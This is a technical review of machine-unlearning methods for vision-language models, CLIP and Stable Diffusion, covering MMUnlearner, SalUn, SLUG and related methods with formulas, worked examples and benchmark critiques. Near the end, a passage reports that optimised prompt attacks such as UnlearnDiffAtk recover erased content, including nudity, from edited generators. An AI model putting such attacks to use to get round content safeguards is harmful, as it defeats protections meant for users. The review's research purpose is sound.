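Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. In the first step, weights A and B have forget gradients of 0.6 and 0.8, and both have a retain gradient of 0.1. Weight A moves by $0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.05$. Weight B moves by $0.1 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.01$, in the direction that improves answers about other people. Gradient difference would have moved B by $+0.07$.

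Weight C shows a weakness of using ratios, which MANU shares. C hardly affects anything, but it affects the target set slightly more than the preserved set, so the mask allows it to be updated. Plain gradient steps do little harm here, since a small gradient produces a small change. But Adam, the optimiser that Huo and colleagues used to train their vanilla models, rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so it could move C about as far as A.

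The mask limits which weights the forget loss can change, but not how far they can move. MMUnlearner still uses gradient ascent on the selected weights, and its loss has no lower bound. The mask also stays fixed as the model changes, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every round of pruning.

### What the ratio adds to SalUn

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SALUN*, introduced a simpler mask for image classifiers and image generators. SalUn looks only at the forget set and opens every weight whose gradient there is large enough:

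$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \left|\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial \theta_i}\right| \ge \gamma$$

SalUn usually sets $\gamma$ to the median of the target gradients, which opens half of the weights to updates. In the example above, the median is 0.35, so SalUn would open A and B. The ratio opens A and C instead. SalUn also freezes the closed weights, so even the retain loss can't change them.

SalUn usually trains the open weights on random wrong labels instead of using gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues compared this with training all the weights on random labels, using a small classifier that had to forget a random tenth of its training images. The average gap from a retrained model, across three accuracy scores and a privacy attack, was 7.15 points without the mask and 1.15 with it. In an image generator that had to forget aeroplanes, a random mask led to noisy pictures and damaged other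 classes, so the benefit there came partly from choosing the right weights.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, reran the classification test and again found a large benefit, with the gap falling from 11.32 points for random labelling to 3.03 for SalUn. With a transformer on a harder set of images, the gap fell only from 9.00 to 7.86. This result is more relevant here because vision-language models consist mostly of transformers.

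Huang and colleagues objected that SalUn can open weights that other knowledge depends on, as it does with B. They derived the steepest path from the current model towards the outputs of a retrained one. Leaving out their separate weighting of each example, the step is

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\alpha\left[\,p_f\,H_f H_r^{-1}(-\nabla\ell_f) + p_r\,\nabla\ell_r\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the two sets' shares of the data. $H_f$ and $H_r$ are the second derivatives of the two losses, calculated at the retrained model. $H_f$ strengthens changes that matter for forgetting, and $H_r^{-1}$ weakens those that would damage the retain set. The factor $H_f H_r^{-1}$ appears only in the forget term, which is the theoretical reason for leaving the retain gradient unmasked.

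Calculating $H_f$ and $H_r$ requires the retrained model, so Huang and colleagues use squared gradients from the original model instead. The factor for each weight is then $F_i(D_f)/F_i(D_r)$, and a threshold turns it into a mask value of 0 or 1. In the worked example, the factor without the threshold would multiply A's forget gradient by 36 and B's by 0.64, while the mask multiplies them by 1 and 0.

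The method of Foster and colleagues had used almost the same ratio before SalUn, but without training. It shrinks each selected weight in proportion to how specialised it is:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D)$$

$D$ is the full training set, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how conservative the method is. If $\lambda = 1$ and the preserved set is used in place of $D$, weight A would keep about 3% of its value.

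There is less evidence for the ratio than for masks in general. When Huang and colleagues added their mask to the rest of their method, the KL divergence from the retrained model fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on the easier images but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on the harder ones. This test compares a ratio mask with no mask, so it doesn't show whether the ratio is better than SalUn's rule. The MMUnlearner paper doesn't compare the two rules on a vision-language model either. MMUnlearner's main addition is its choice of preserved data, which includes text facts about the people whose faces the model should forget.

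### Results on MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench. The baseline for each model is the loss-based method that forgot the most on images. The scores are consistent with a 5% forget set with 125 image questions.

| Model and method | Image, people to forget | Image, retain set | Image, celebrities | Text, people to forget | Text, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
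| LLaVA-1.5-7B, vanilla | 45.8% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.0% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vanilla | 55.2% | 56.0% | 77.3% | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| KL minimisation | 45.6% | 35.9% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 55.6% |
| MMUnlearner | 44.0% | 56.0% | 75.3% | 54.4% | 55.7% |

On LLaVA, MMUnlearner lowered image accuracy by 14.6 points for the people to forget and by only 1.0 for the retain set, which is clear evidence of selective forgetting. Accuracy for the people to forget ended at 31.2%, or 39 correct answers, not far above the 31 expected from guessing. Gradient difference left 50 correct. The gap of 11 questions (8.8 points) is fairly large for this benchmark, but its standard error is about six points if the two scores are treated as independent.

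MMUnlearner did much less to protect text knowledge about the same people. Accuracy on text questions about them fell by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 5.9 for the four loss-based methods, a difference of one or two questions. MMUnlearner did better on text questions about the retain set, where it lost 2.4 points and the loss-based methods lost 5.3 to 6.0.

The pattern is nearly the opposite for Qwen2-VL, where the main benefit of MMUnlearner was that it did less damage. The model forgot only two more image questions with MMUnlearner than with KL minimisation, and its score of 44.0% is still far from chance. But it kept all of its image accuracy on the retain set with MMUnlearner, while it lost 20 points with KL minimisation. Its text accuracy on the people to forget barely changed with MMUnlearner and fell by nearly 10 points with KL minimisation.

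One example from Huo and colleagues shows the intended behaviour. Anika Graves is an invented architect born in 1985. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model called her a marine biologist when shown her photo but still gave the right birth year when asked about her by name. After unlearning with each of the four loss-based methods, the model instead gave the right profession from the photo and the wrong birth year from the name.

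Results on CLEAR, the less stable benchmark, support the same conclusion. MMUnlearner lowered LLaVA's image accuracy from 63.3% to 36.2% on the forget set and from 54.0% to 46.6% on the retain set. NPO lowered forget-set accuracy less, to 40.4%, and retain-set accuracy more, to 38.6%. ROUGE-L on text questions about the people to forget fell from 0.367 to 0.348 with MMUnlearner and to 0.285 with NPO. On Qwen2-VL, MMUnlearner lowered forget-set accuracy from 67.0% to 50.0% and left retain-set accuracy at 70.9%.

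As with MIP-Editor, the false answers on CLEAR changed details that the model didn't need to forget. Shown a photo of Hina Ameen at a desk, the model described "Astrid Johansen", a prize-winning author standing in front of a bookshelf. The bookshelf was in the picture, but the prize was invented and the woman was sitting down. After gradient ascent, the model did much worse and only repeated the word "thought".

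### How fair the comparison is

Huo and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for every method, although the methods respond differently to the same settings. Gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's image accuracy by only 2.6 points, so it may have needed more training or a higher learning rate. A better test would tune the methods until they all caused equal forgetting, then compare how much each damaged the knowledge the model should keep.

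The preserved set also gave MMUnlearner information that the baselines lacked. According to the paper, the text questions were used only for evaluation, but its mask formula includes text questions about the people to forget. MMUnlearner never trained on those answers, but they affected which weights the forget loss could change. If the mask used the same questions as the test, MMUnlearner's text scores are somewhat inflated. The paper doesn't include a natural baseline, which is gradient difference with the text facts added to its retain set.

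It is also surprising that MMUnlearner forgot more than gradient difference on LLaVA, since the mask can only block forget updates. Huo and colleagues argue that the forget and retain losses conflict when both act on the same weights, and that the mask reduces this conflict. The two methods may also differ in more than the mask. In the released code, Huo and colleagues call the training script "manifold", a term from the method of Huang and colleagues, which alternates a forgetting step with several steps on the retain set. If the script does the same, that schedule could explain some of the improvement.

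### Which component has to change

A further experiment on LLaVA compared masks for different parts of the model. The projector is called the connector in the paper.

| Component | Image, people to forget | Image, retain set | Image, celebrities | Text, people to forget | Text, retain set | Text, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 45.8% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 38.4% | 37.5% | 54.9% |
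| Language model and projector | 30.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% | 33.4% | 36.9% | 53.9% |
| Vision encoder | 33.6% | 42.4% | 38.3% | 33.0% | 37.5% | 51.1% |
| All three | 31.2% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 34.2% | 35.1% | 54.9% |

Updating the language model and projector was enough to make the model forget the faces, even though the vision encoder had also been trainable when the model learned them. Updating only the vision encoder removed the targeted people almost as well, but it lowered image accuracy on real celebrities by 9.1 points.

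Huo and colleagues attribute that damage to the preserved set, which contains no real people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mask for the language model was also made without real people, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points in that case. More likely, the encoder uses the same visual features for real and invented faces, so changing those features affects both.

The text scores in the vision-encoder row need another explanation. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on text questions about the people to forget and by 3.8 points on those about celebrities, but changing the encoder alone can't affect answers to text-only questions. Either some of the scores are wrong or the language model changed as well.

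The update rule could explain such a change. If the mask confined only the forget loss to the encoder, the retain loss could still train the language model on image questions about other people. That training might overwrite facts about Clara, since the retain loss does not penalize forgetting them. This would also explain why text accuracy on the people to forget fell by a similar amount, 4.2 to 5.4 points, whichever component the mask covered. A run with the retain loss alone would show how much of the drop in text accuracy it causes, and the mask could not prevent that part.

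The weights that changed most in LLaVA were concentrated in the middle attention and feed-forward layers of the language model, which one might not expect from a method that targets faces. Earlier research, as Huo and colleagues summarise it, links early attention layers to the transfer of visual information and middle feed-forward layers to storing it. The changes may have broken the link between a recognised face and facts about the person instead of erasing the face itself. In that case, the encoder might still distinguish Clara from other people. The paper doesn't test this, or whether the model recognises her again after further training.

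### How much the method depends on architecture

The calculation needs only a gradient for every weight, so it hardly depends on the model's architecture. But the mask is specific to one set of weights, so a new model needs a new mask. Storing two scores for every weight also takes considerable memory.

The choice of preserved data relies on a stronger assumption, that recognising a face and recalling facts about the person depend on different weights. If they depend on the same weights, those weights also matter for the text questions in $P$, and the ratio tends to fall below 1. The mask then protects them, so the model can forget only by changing other weights. The results suggest that the two sets of weights are partly separate in LLaVA and more separate in Qwen2-VL, though Qwen2-VL also forgot less.

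*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adopts the same goal but trains only the visual components, which leaves text answers unchanged. It also argues that the narrower goal is more flexible, since a developer who wants to remove everything can run an ordinary text unlearning method afterwards. MMUnlearner could in principle remove everything in one run by moving the text questions about Clara from the preserved set to the target set and adding them to the forget loss, but Huo and colleagues did not test this.

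The different goals also make it misleading to rank MMUnlearner's scores against MANU's. MANU is meant to remove facts from both images and text, and its main results average accuracy across the two. By that measure, MMUnlearner lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the people to forget by 9.4 points, from 42.1% to 32.7%. The MANU paper reports a fall of 10.4 points on the same model and benchmark, also with 5% of the people to be forgotten. However, part of MMUnlearner's fall came from losses in text accuracy, which it was meant to preserve. If it had reduced image accuracy to chance and kept all of its text accuracy, the average would have been 31.7%, which would fully meet MMUnlearner's goal but count as incomplete forgetting under MANU's.

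## Changing a single layer in one step: SLUG

MMUnlearner picks individual weights from throughout the model and trains them over many steps. SLUG (Single Layer Unlearning Gradient) calculates the gradients once, picks one layer and changes it in a single step. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2025) builds the method around CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021.

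CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on images and their captions. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can then name the person in a photo by comparing the photo's embedding with the embeddings of a list of names and picking the closest.

Many larger systems use one of CLIP's two encoders. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, and Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts. Cai and colleagues could therefore test the same kind of edit on CLIP itself, on an image generator and on a vision-language model.

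### A loss that separates a face from a name

CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For an image with embedding $v_i$ and a caption with embedding $t_i$, the training loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v_i, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $j$ runs over all the captions in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The full loss averages this with a mirror version that compares each caption with all the images. It is called a contrastive loss, because it rewards a high similarity to the right caption and a low similarity to the others.

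SLUG uses the contrastive loss for the retain set. For the forget set, which contains photos and captions of one person, it uses only the similarity of matching pairs:

$$L_f = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_i \left(1 - \cos(v_i, t_i)\right)$$

Suppose a photo has the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the person's name has $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their cosine is 0.96, so the forget loss is 0.04. If an edit moves the photo's embedding to $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine falls to 0 and the loss rises to 1. Unlearning means raising this loss, as in gradient ascent, but the loss cannot exceed 2.

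Cai and colleagues report that the contrastive loss works poorly as a forget loss. One likely reason is that every caption in the forget set names the same person. The contrastive loss would rise if a photo of Elon Musk became more similar to other captions about him, but that wouldn't separate his face from his name.

### Scoring the layers

What SLUG calls a layer is a single weight matrix, such as one of the two matrices in a feed-forward block, and not a whole transformer layer. For each matrix $\theta_l$, SLUG calculates the gradient $g_f$ of the forget loss and the gradient $g_r$ of the retain loss, and from them two scores:

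$$\text{Importance}(l) = \frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}, \qquad \text{Alignment}(l) = \cos(g_f, g_r)$$

Importance is the size of the forget gradient relative to the size of the weights. Alignment measures whether a change that raises the forget loss would also raise the retain loss. For a small step of size $\lambda$ along the forget gradient, the two losses change by about

$$\Delta L_f \approx \lambda\lVert g_f\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta L_r \approx \lambda\lVert g_f\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert\cos(g_f, g_r)$$

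With an alignment of zero, the step does almost no harm to the retain set at first, and with a negative alignment it even helps. (The update printed in the paper subtracts the forget gradient, which would strengthen the link between face and name. This is probably a slip, because the paper's own objective maximises the forget loss.)

The approximation holds only for small steps, since it doesn't account for how the gradients change during the step. The alignment score also doesn't account for the size of $g_r$. A trained model's retain gradient can be close to zero, and its direction may then depend heavily on which images are in the retain set. Cai and colleagues used about 7,900 images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images.

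SLUG keeps every layer that no other layer beats on both scores (the Pareto front). For each of these layers, it searches for a step size that brings recognition of the person to zero on a small validation set, and it measures the model's accuracy on other images. It then chooses the layer and step size with the lowest recognition of the person, breaking ties by the highest accuracy on the other images.

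### Three layers worked by hand

The table shows three layers with invented values.

| Layer | Size of forget gradient | Size of weights | Importance | Alignment | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.10 | No |

Layer C drops out because B is both more important and less aligned. A and B both stay because A is more important than B, but B is less aligned.

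SLUG starts the search at a tenth of the layer's importance, which is 0.012 for B. Suppose CLIP stops recognising the person once the step size reaches 0.07. The search doubles the step to 0.024, 0.048 and 0.096. At 0.096 recognition is zero, so the search tries the midpoint between 0.048 and 0.096, which is 0.072 and also works. The next three steps, 0.060, 0.066 and 0.069, are too small. The search then tries 0.0705, which is large enough, and 0.06975, which is slightly too small. After these ten tries, the smallest successful step is 0.0705. It changes the layer by $0.0705 \times 3 \approx 0.21$, less than 1% of the size of its weights.

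The same search on A would also reach zero recognition at some step size. If accuracy on other images were 52% after editing A and 59% after editing B, SLUG would edit B.

The edit therefore takes one step, but finding it takes more work. On CLIP, each try took 6.6 seconds with a validation set of 2,500 images, so ten tries took over a minute for each layer on the front. The images came from ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in 1,000 classes, and were 5% of the set that Cai and colleagues later used for the final score. The overlap probably matters little, because accuracy after unlearning was 58.83% with 500 validation images and 60.04% with all 50,000.

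### Results on CLIP

For each celebrity, Cai and colleagues collected 1,000 to 6,000 captioned photos from LAION-400M as the forget set. They tested recognition on 100 people from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photos, choosing people who appear often in the training data. The table shows how often CLIP's first choice was right.

| Method | Forgotten person | ImageNet | Other celebrities |
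|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.05% | 60.12% | 61.38% |
| Gradient ascent, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 0.00% | 35.88% | 24.92% |
| Gradient ascent, learning rate $10^{-7}$ | 0.00% | 60.03% | 53.86% |
| SalUn, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 0.00% | 55.45% | 26.11% |
| SalUn, learning rate $10^{-7}$ | 3.33% | 60.26% | 55.81% |
| SLUG | 0.00% | 59.96% | 58.32% |

At the higher learning rate, gradient ascent and SalUn, which trains only weights with a large forget gradient, both destroyed most of CLIP's ability to recognise other celebrities. At the lower rate, neither noticeably reduced CLIP's performance on ImageNet, so SLUG's advantage was limited to recognition of the other celebrities. This fell by 3.1 points with SLUG, 7.5 with gradient ascent and 5.6 with SalUn.

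Part of that advantage may come from tuning. SLUG searched for the right step size for each person, while the other methods ran for ten iterations at one of two learning rates, a factor of ten apart. Gradient ascent had already reached zero at the lower rate, so stopping earlier might have preserved more.

Zero accuracy may also be too low a target. Given 100 names to choose from, a CLIP model that had never seen the person would rank the right name in its top five about 5% of the time by chance. After SLUG, CLIP did so 0.00% of the time. SLUG's search raises the step size until recognition reaches zero, so the edited model can rank the right name lower than a model that had never seen the person would.

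SLUG also removed seven types of object, such as castles and school buses. Accuracy on each fell to zero, and accuracy on the rest of ImageNet fell by at most about two points. To remove several people at once, SLUG uses the original gradients to pick a layer for each person, then changes all the chosen layers together. Cai and colleagues did this for up to six people, but they report no accuracy scores, only a grid of similarities for a few celebrities.

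### What the choice of layer contributes

Cai and colleagues repeated the CLIP experiment with other ways of choosing what to change and averaged the results over five people. Every version took a single step along the forget gradient.

| What changes | Forgotten person | ImageNet | Other celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG's layer | 0.00% | 59.96% | 58.32% |
| Layer with the highest importance | 0.00% | 21.04% | 42.00% |
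| Layer with the lowest alignment | 0.00% | 31.08% | 54.16% |
| One random layer | 0.00% | 33.38% | 52.90% |
| All layers on the Pareto front | 0.00% | 59.92% | 51.64% |
| All layers | 0.00% | 59.70% | 53.74% |
| Important weights from the whole network | 4.44% | 48.23% | 37.38% |

The choice of layer matters when only one is edited. Changing a random layer made CLIP forget the person but cut its ImageNet accuracy almost in half.

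Neither score alone is a good way to choose the layer. The paper describes the random layer as the worst choice overall, but changing the layer with the highest importance gave worse results on both ImageNet and the other celebrities. That layer may be just as important for everything else, like weight B in the MMUnlearner example.

It is less clear that the two scores together find the right layer. SLUG tries every layer on the Pareto front and keeps the one that does best on the validation images, so some of its success comes from trial and error. The paper doesn't include the obvious control of running the same search on a few randomly chosen layers and keeping the best.

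Updating the whole network in one step left ImageNet accuracy at 59.70%, about as high as updating only SLUG's layer. This further limits the case for localisation, since CLIP doesn't need a carefully chosen layer to keep its general abilities. SLUG's layer did keep 4.6 points more accuracy on the other celebrities, whose faces and names are most likely to share weights with the target. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the comparison with a random layer suggests.

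This version also tests the use of a single gradient. One step on all layers scored nearly the same (59.70% and 53.74%) as ten iterations of gradient ascent at the lower learning rate (60.03% and 53.86%). Recalculating the gradient therefore seems to add little in CLIP, which supports SLUG's main shortcut.

The best layer also differs between models, so a developer would have to run the search again for each new one. To remove knowledge of Elon Musk, SLUG chose an attention matrix in the image encoder of one version of CLIP, a feed-forward matrix in the image encoder of a larger version, and a matrix in the text encoder of the largest version, which has 1.1 billion weights. Editing the text encoder would not change LLaVA, which uses only the image encoder.

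Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, object that editing one layer is brittle when several layers hold the knowledge. Their method combines SLUG's two scores into one:

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}\left(1 - \cos(g_f, g_r)\right)^{\alpha}$$

RAZOR edits every layer whose score passes a threshold, and if the model still recognises the target, it recalculates the scores and adds another layer. With $\alpha = 1$, the three layers in the worked example would score 0.120, 0.114 and 0.072, so a threshold of 0.1 would select layers A and B. RAZOR's update also includes the retain gradient, which SLUG uses only to choose a layer.

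The ablation gives some reason to doubt that changing more layers helps. When Cai and colleagues changed all the layers on the Pareto front, recognition of other celebrities fell to 51.64%, the lowest of the three versions that preserved ImageNet accuracy. But they changed those layers along the forget gradient only, so the result doesn't show whether RAZOR's gentler update would do better.

### Image generation on UnlearnCanvas

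The best evidence for SLUG's efficiency comes from image generation. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) introduced *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark of 20 objects, such as dogs and horses, in 60 artistic styles. They trained a version of Stable Diffusion to generate every combination and a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. A method removes one style or object at a time and gets three scores. If the target is the Van Gogh style, the forgetting score is the share of images generated from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier assigns to another style. The second score is the share of images in the right style when the prompt asks for a different style, and the third is the share with the right object.

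The table compares SLUG with three of the nine methods the benchmark originally covered. ESD retrains the generator to steer away from the target, and SEOT changes the prompt's embedding while the model runs.

| Method | Removing a style: forgotten / other styles / objects | Removing an object: forgotten / other objects / styles | Time | Memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% / 81.0% / 94.0% | 92.2% / 55.8% / 44.2% | 6,163 s | 17.8 GB | 4.3 GB |
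| SalUn | 86.3% / 90.4% / 95.1% | 86.9% / 96.4% / 99.6% | 667 s | 30.8 GB | 4.0 GB |
| SEOT | 56.9% / 94.7% / 84.3% | 23.3% / 95.6% / 82.7% | 95 s | 7.3 GB | 0.0 GB |
| SLUG | 86.3% / 84.6% / 88.4% | 75.4% / 77.5% / 81.2% | 39 s | 3.61 GB | 0.04 GB |

SLUG was the fastest of the ten methods and used the least memory. It also needs little storage because it keeps gradients only for the few layers on the Pareto front. SalUn matched SLUG at forgetting styles and beat it on the other five scores by 6 to 19 points. SalUn took about 11 minutes and SLUG took 39 seconds, a difference that hardly matters for a single request. The difference in memory may matter more, since SalUn's 30.8 GB requires an expensive graphics card and SLUG's 3.61 GB does not.

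The efficiency figures are a best case for SLUG. Cai and colleagues measured time with 16 images per batch and memory with one, so SLUG did not necessarily achieve both figures in the same run. They took the other methods' figures from the benchmark paper, which may have used different hardware. The 39 seconds may also cover only the gradient computation, not the search for a step size. That search generates ten images per try, and generating a hundred images per layer would take a while on their graphics card.

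Cai and colleagues summarized the table by averaging each method's relative gap from the best result on each measure. SLUG had the smallest average gap (0.15), followed by SEOT (0.46). Time dominates this average, because a method that takes ten times as long as SLUG has a time gap of 9, while the gaps in accuracy are below 1. On forgetting, retention and image quality alone, SalUn had the smallest average gap (0.06) and SLUG came fourth (0.19).

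The example images also show side effects. After SLUG removed Elon Musk from the generator, prompts with his name produced images of electronic circuits. Removing "avocado chair" made the generator worse at drawing both avocados and chairs. Cai and colleagues suggest that it builds the unusual object from the two ordinary ones, so removing the combination also damages its parts.

### Removing celebrities from LLaVA

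Cai and colleagues also edited the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing one matrix with 4.19 million weights, about 0.06% of the model. They removed ten celebrities, one at a time, and showed each edited model 100 photos of the person with the question "What is the name of the person in the image?" They measured the damage with three general tests of image understanding (GQA, MMBench and MME).

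| Model | Recognises the person | GQA | MMBench | MME perception | MME cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 99.5% | 61.28 | 62.97 | 1481 | 324 |
| Average of ten edited models | 2.8% | 60.24 | 59.95 | 1296 | 313 |
| Without Tom Cruise | 0.0% | 61.13 | 61.86 | 1413 | 352 |
| Without Lady Gaga | 3.0% | 58.55 | 55.58 | 1178 | 270 |

(The paper's formula defines the first score as the share of misidentified photos, but the numbers make sense only as the share that the model recognised.)

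The forgetting is nearly complete. A score close to zero is a sensible target here, unlike in a multiple-choice test, because a model that had never seen Tom Cruise would almost never guess his name. The edited model's answers were also reasonable; for example, it described Taylor Swift as a woman when shown her.

The damage is small on GQA but larger on MME perception, which tests whether the model can identify what is in an image. The MME perception score fell whichever of the ten celebrities was removed, by 12.5% on average. The test includes questions about celebrities, which may explain part of the fall, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for each part of the test. The damage also varied by celebrity. Removing Lady Gaga lowered the MMBench score by 7.4 points, while removing Tom Cruise lowered it by 1.1.

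Cai and colleagues report no score for how well the edited LLaVA recognised other celebrities, only a few sample answers in which it still named them correctly. This is a serious gap because the edits to CLIP did the most harm to its recognition of other celebrities. The vision-encoder version of MMUnlearner had the same side effect on LLaVA.

Because SLUG leaves the language model unchanged, LLaVA can still answer text questions about the person. The method therefore suits the narrower goal of stopping the model from recognising Clara in photos. Cai and colleagues did not test it on MLLMU-Bench or CLEAR, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of MANU, MIP-Editor or MMUnlearner.

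SLUG's forget loss compares a photo with a name, so it also needs a text encoder that matches the vision encoder. CLIP provides one for LLaVA-1.5, but a model would need a different loss if its developers trained the vision encoder without a text encoder or heavily changed the vision encoder afterwards.

### Attacks and open questions

Cai and colleagues don't claim that SLUG erases a person or concept completely. In Stable Diffusion, its edits withstood two simple attempts to recover what had been removed, at least in the example images. One attempt combined several prompts to reconstruct Elon Musk, and the other stored the edited model's weights at lower precision.

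Attackers with access to the weights did much better. After SLUG removed nudity from Stable Diffusion, 16.9% of a set of test prompts still produced it. When an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk optimised the prompts against the edited model, the figure rose to 90.3%. For images of churches, it rose from 4% to 80%. ESD resisted the same attack somewhat better, with rates of 76.1% for nudity and 60% for churches. The weakness is common among unlearning methods for image generators. When Zhang and colleagues used this attack on the nine methods in UnlearnCanvas, every forgetting score fell below 60%.

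Cai and colleagues also have no theory of why changing one layer is enough, or of when it would fail. The edit may only break the match between a face and a name in one layer of the encoder, while the other layers still carry the features that distinguish the face. If so, further training could quickly restore the match. The SLUG paper leaves relearning tests to later work, and Lin and colleagues have since included SLUG in their relearning tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

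## A comparison on one model, with relearning tests

The MANU, MIP-Editor, MMUnlearner and SLUG papers used different models, people and questions, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. In May 2026 Lin and colleagues ran twelve unlearning methods on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and then trained the unlearned models further to see whether the knowledge came back. Their comparison includes MMUnlearner and SLUG but not MANU or MIP-Editor.

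### Ten celebrities and three questions

Lin and colleagues chose ten public figures from VGGFace2, a collection of face photos, with 500 photos of each. The model had to forget the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne. The other seven, including Benedict Cumberbatch and Shinzō Abe, formed the retain set. The test used a fifth of the photos, 300 of the people to forget and 700 of the others.

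The model already knew these people from its original training, so the test is closer to a real deletion request than a test with invented people would be. But nobody has a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained without them, so the target score for the methods is unknown.

Each photo came with one of three questions. The original question asked for the person's name, a paraphrase asked the model to identify the person, and a yes-or-no question asked whether the photo showed, for example, Alex Ferguson. The forgetting score is the share of forget-set photos for which the answer doesn't contain the name or, on yes-or-no questions, isn't "yes", so a model that writes nonsense gets a perfect score. The retention score is the share of retain-set photos for which the answer contains the right name or, on yes-or-no questions, is "yes".

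General utility is the average score on four image-understanding benchmarks. Every question about the celebrities includes a photo, so the comparison doesn't measure what information about Ferguson the models can still produce when a prompt gives his name without a photo.

### Results before any further training

The table gives percentages for the original naming question and the yes-or-no question. WGA is a version of gradient ascent that puts less weight on words to which the model already assigns a low probability. RMU is the original misdirection method that MIP-Editor builds on.

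| Method | Naming, forgetting | Naming, retention | Yes-or-no, forgetting | Yes-or-no, retention | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 22.67 | 81.14 | 2.00 | 99.14 | 59.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.14 | 46.60 |
| Gradient difference | 100.00 | 1.57 | 75.00 | 6.29 | 52.59 |
| NPO | 99.67 | 4.71 | 99.67 | 0.14 | 54.56 |
| RMU | 54.00 | 40.57 | 23.33 | 94.29 | 59.35 |
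| WGA | 39.67 | 93.43 | 76.67 | 97.71 | 59.40 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 | 86.86 | 59.00 | 99.29 | 60.67 |
| SLUG | 95.67 | 21.29 | 11.33 | 95.00 | 26.28 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 | 40.29 | 7.00 | 95.00 | 58.83 |
| HFRU, first stage only | 99.67 | 90.57 | 91.00 | 74.00 | 60.50 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 99.14 | 96.00 | 99.43 | 60.47 |

Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO stopped the model from naming almost anyone. MMUnlearner and HFRU both removed the three names and kept the other seven, without lowering general utility. SLUG removed most of the names but more than halved the model's general utility.

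MMUnlearner did better here than in the tests by Huo and colleagues, where Qwen2-VL-7B still scored far above chance on multiple-choice questions about the people it was meant to forget. The type of question may explain part of the difference. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions both show the model the right answer, and MMUnlearner's model still answered "yes" to the yes-or-no questions for 123 of the 300 photos.

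A score near 60% on 300 photos has a standard error of about three points, so the 37-point gap between MMUnlearner and HFRU on these photos is too large to be chance. But the photos show only three people, and scores for three others could differ by much more than three points. The team that ran the comparison also developed HFRU on the same model and ten celebrities, and increased its training for them after weak early results. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified some implementation details to treat all methods alike, which may have lowered the scores of methods they knew less well.

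### What a yes-or-no question reveals

To answer the naming question, the model has to write the name, so unlearning can succeed just by making the name an unlikely answer. A yes-or-no question already contains the name, so the model only has to write "yes", a word that unlearning did not penalise.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a model scores each possible answer by adding the match between face and name to a general bias toward writing that answer, whatever the photo. For a photo of Ferguson, the match is 5 for "Ferguson" and 2 for "Wenger", while "I can't identify this person" scores 3. With all biases at zero, the model writes "Ferguson" with a probability of $e^5/(e^5+e^2+e^3) \approx 84\%$. Unlearning that lowers the bias toward "Ferguson" by 6 cuts this to about 1%. The match is still 5, so a model that uses the match to answer whether the photo shows Ferguson will still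 answer "yes".

*VL-Eraser*, a CVPR 2026 paper, finds that traditional unlearning methods tend to disrupt the alignment between images and text, which leaves the forgetting incomplete.

The yes-or-no test has a serious weakness, though, because the question always names the person in the photo. A model that answers "yes" to everything would score 0 for forgetting and 100 for retention without recognising anyone. The vanilla model may already be biased towards "yes", since it gave that answer for 98% of the forget-set photos but could name the person in only 77%. Asking whether a photo of somebody else shows Ferguson would distinguish recognition from a tendency to answer "yes".

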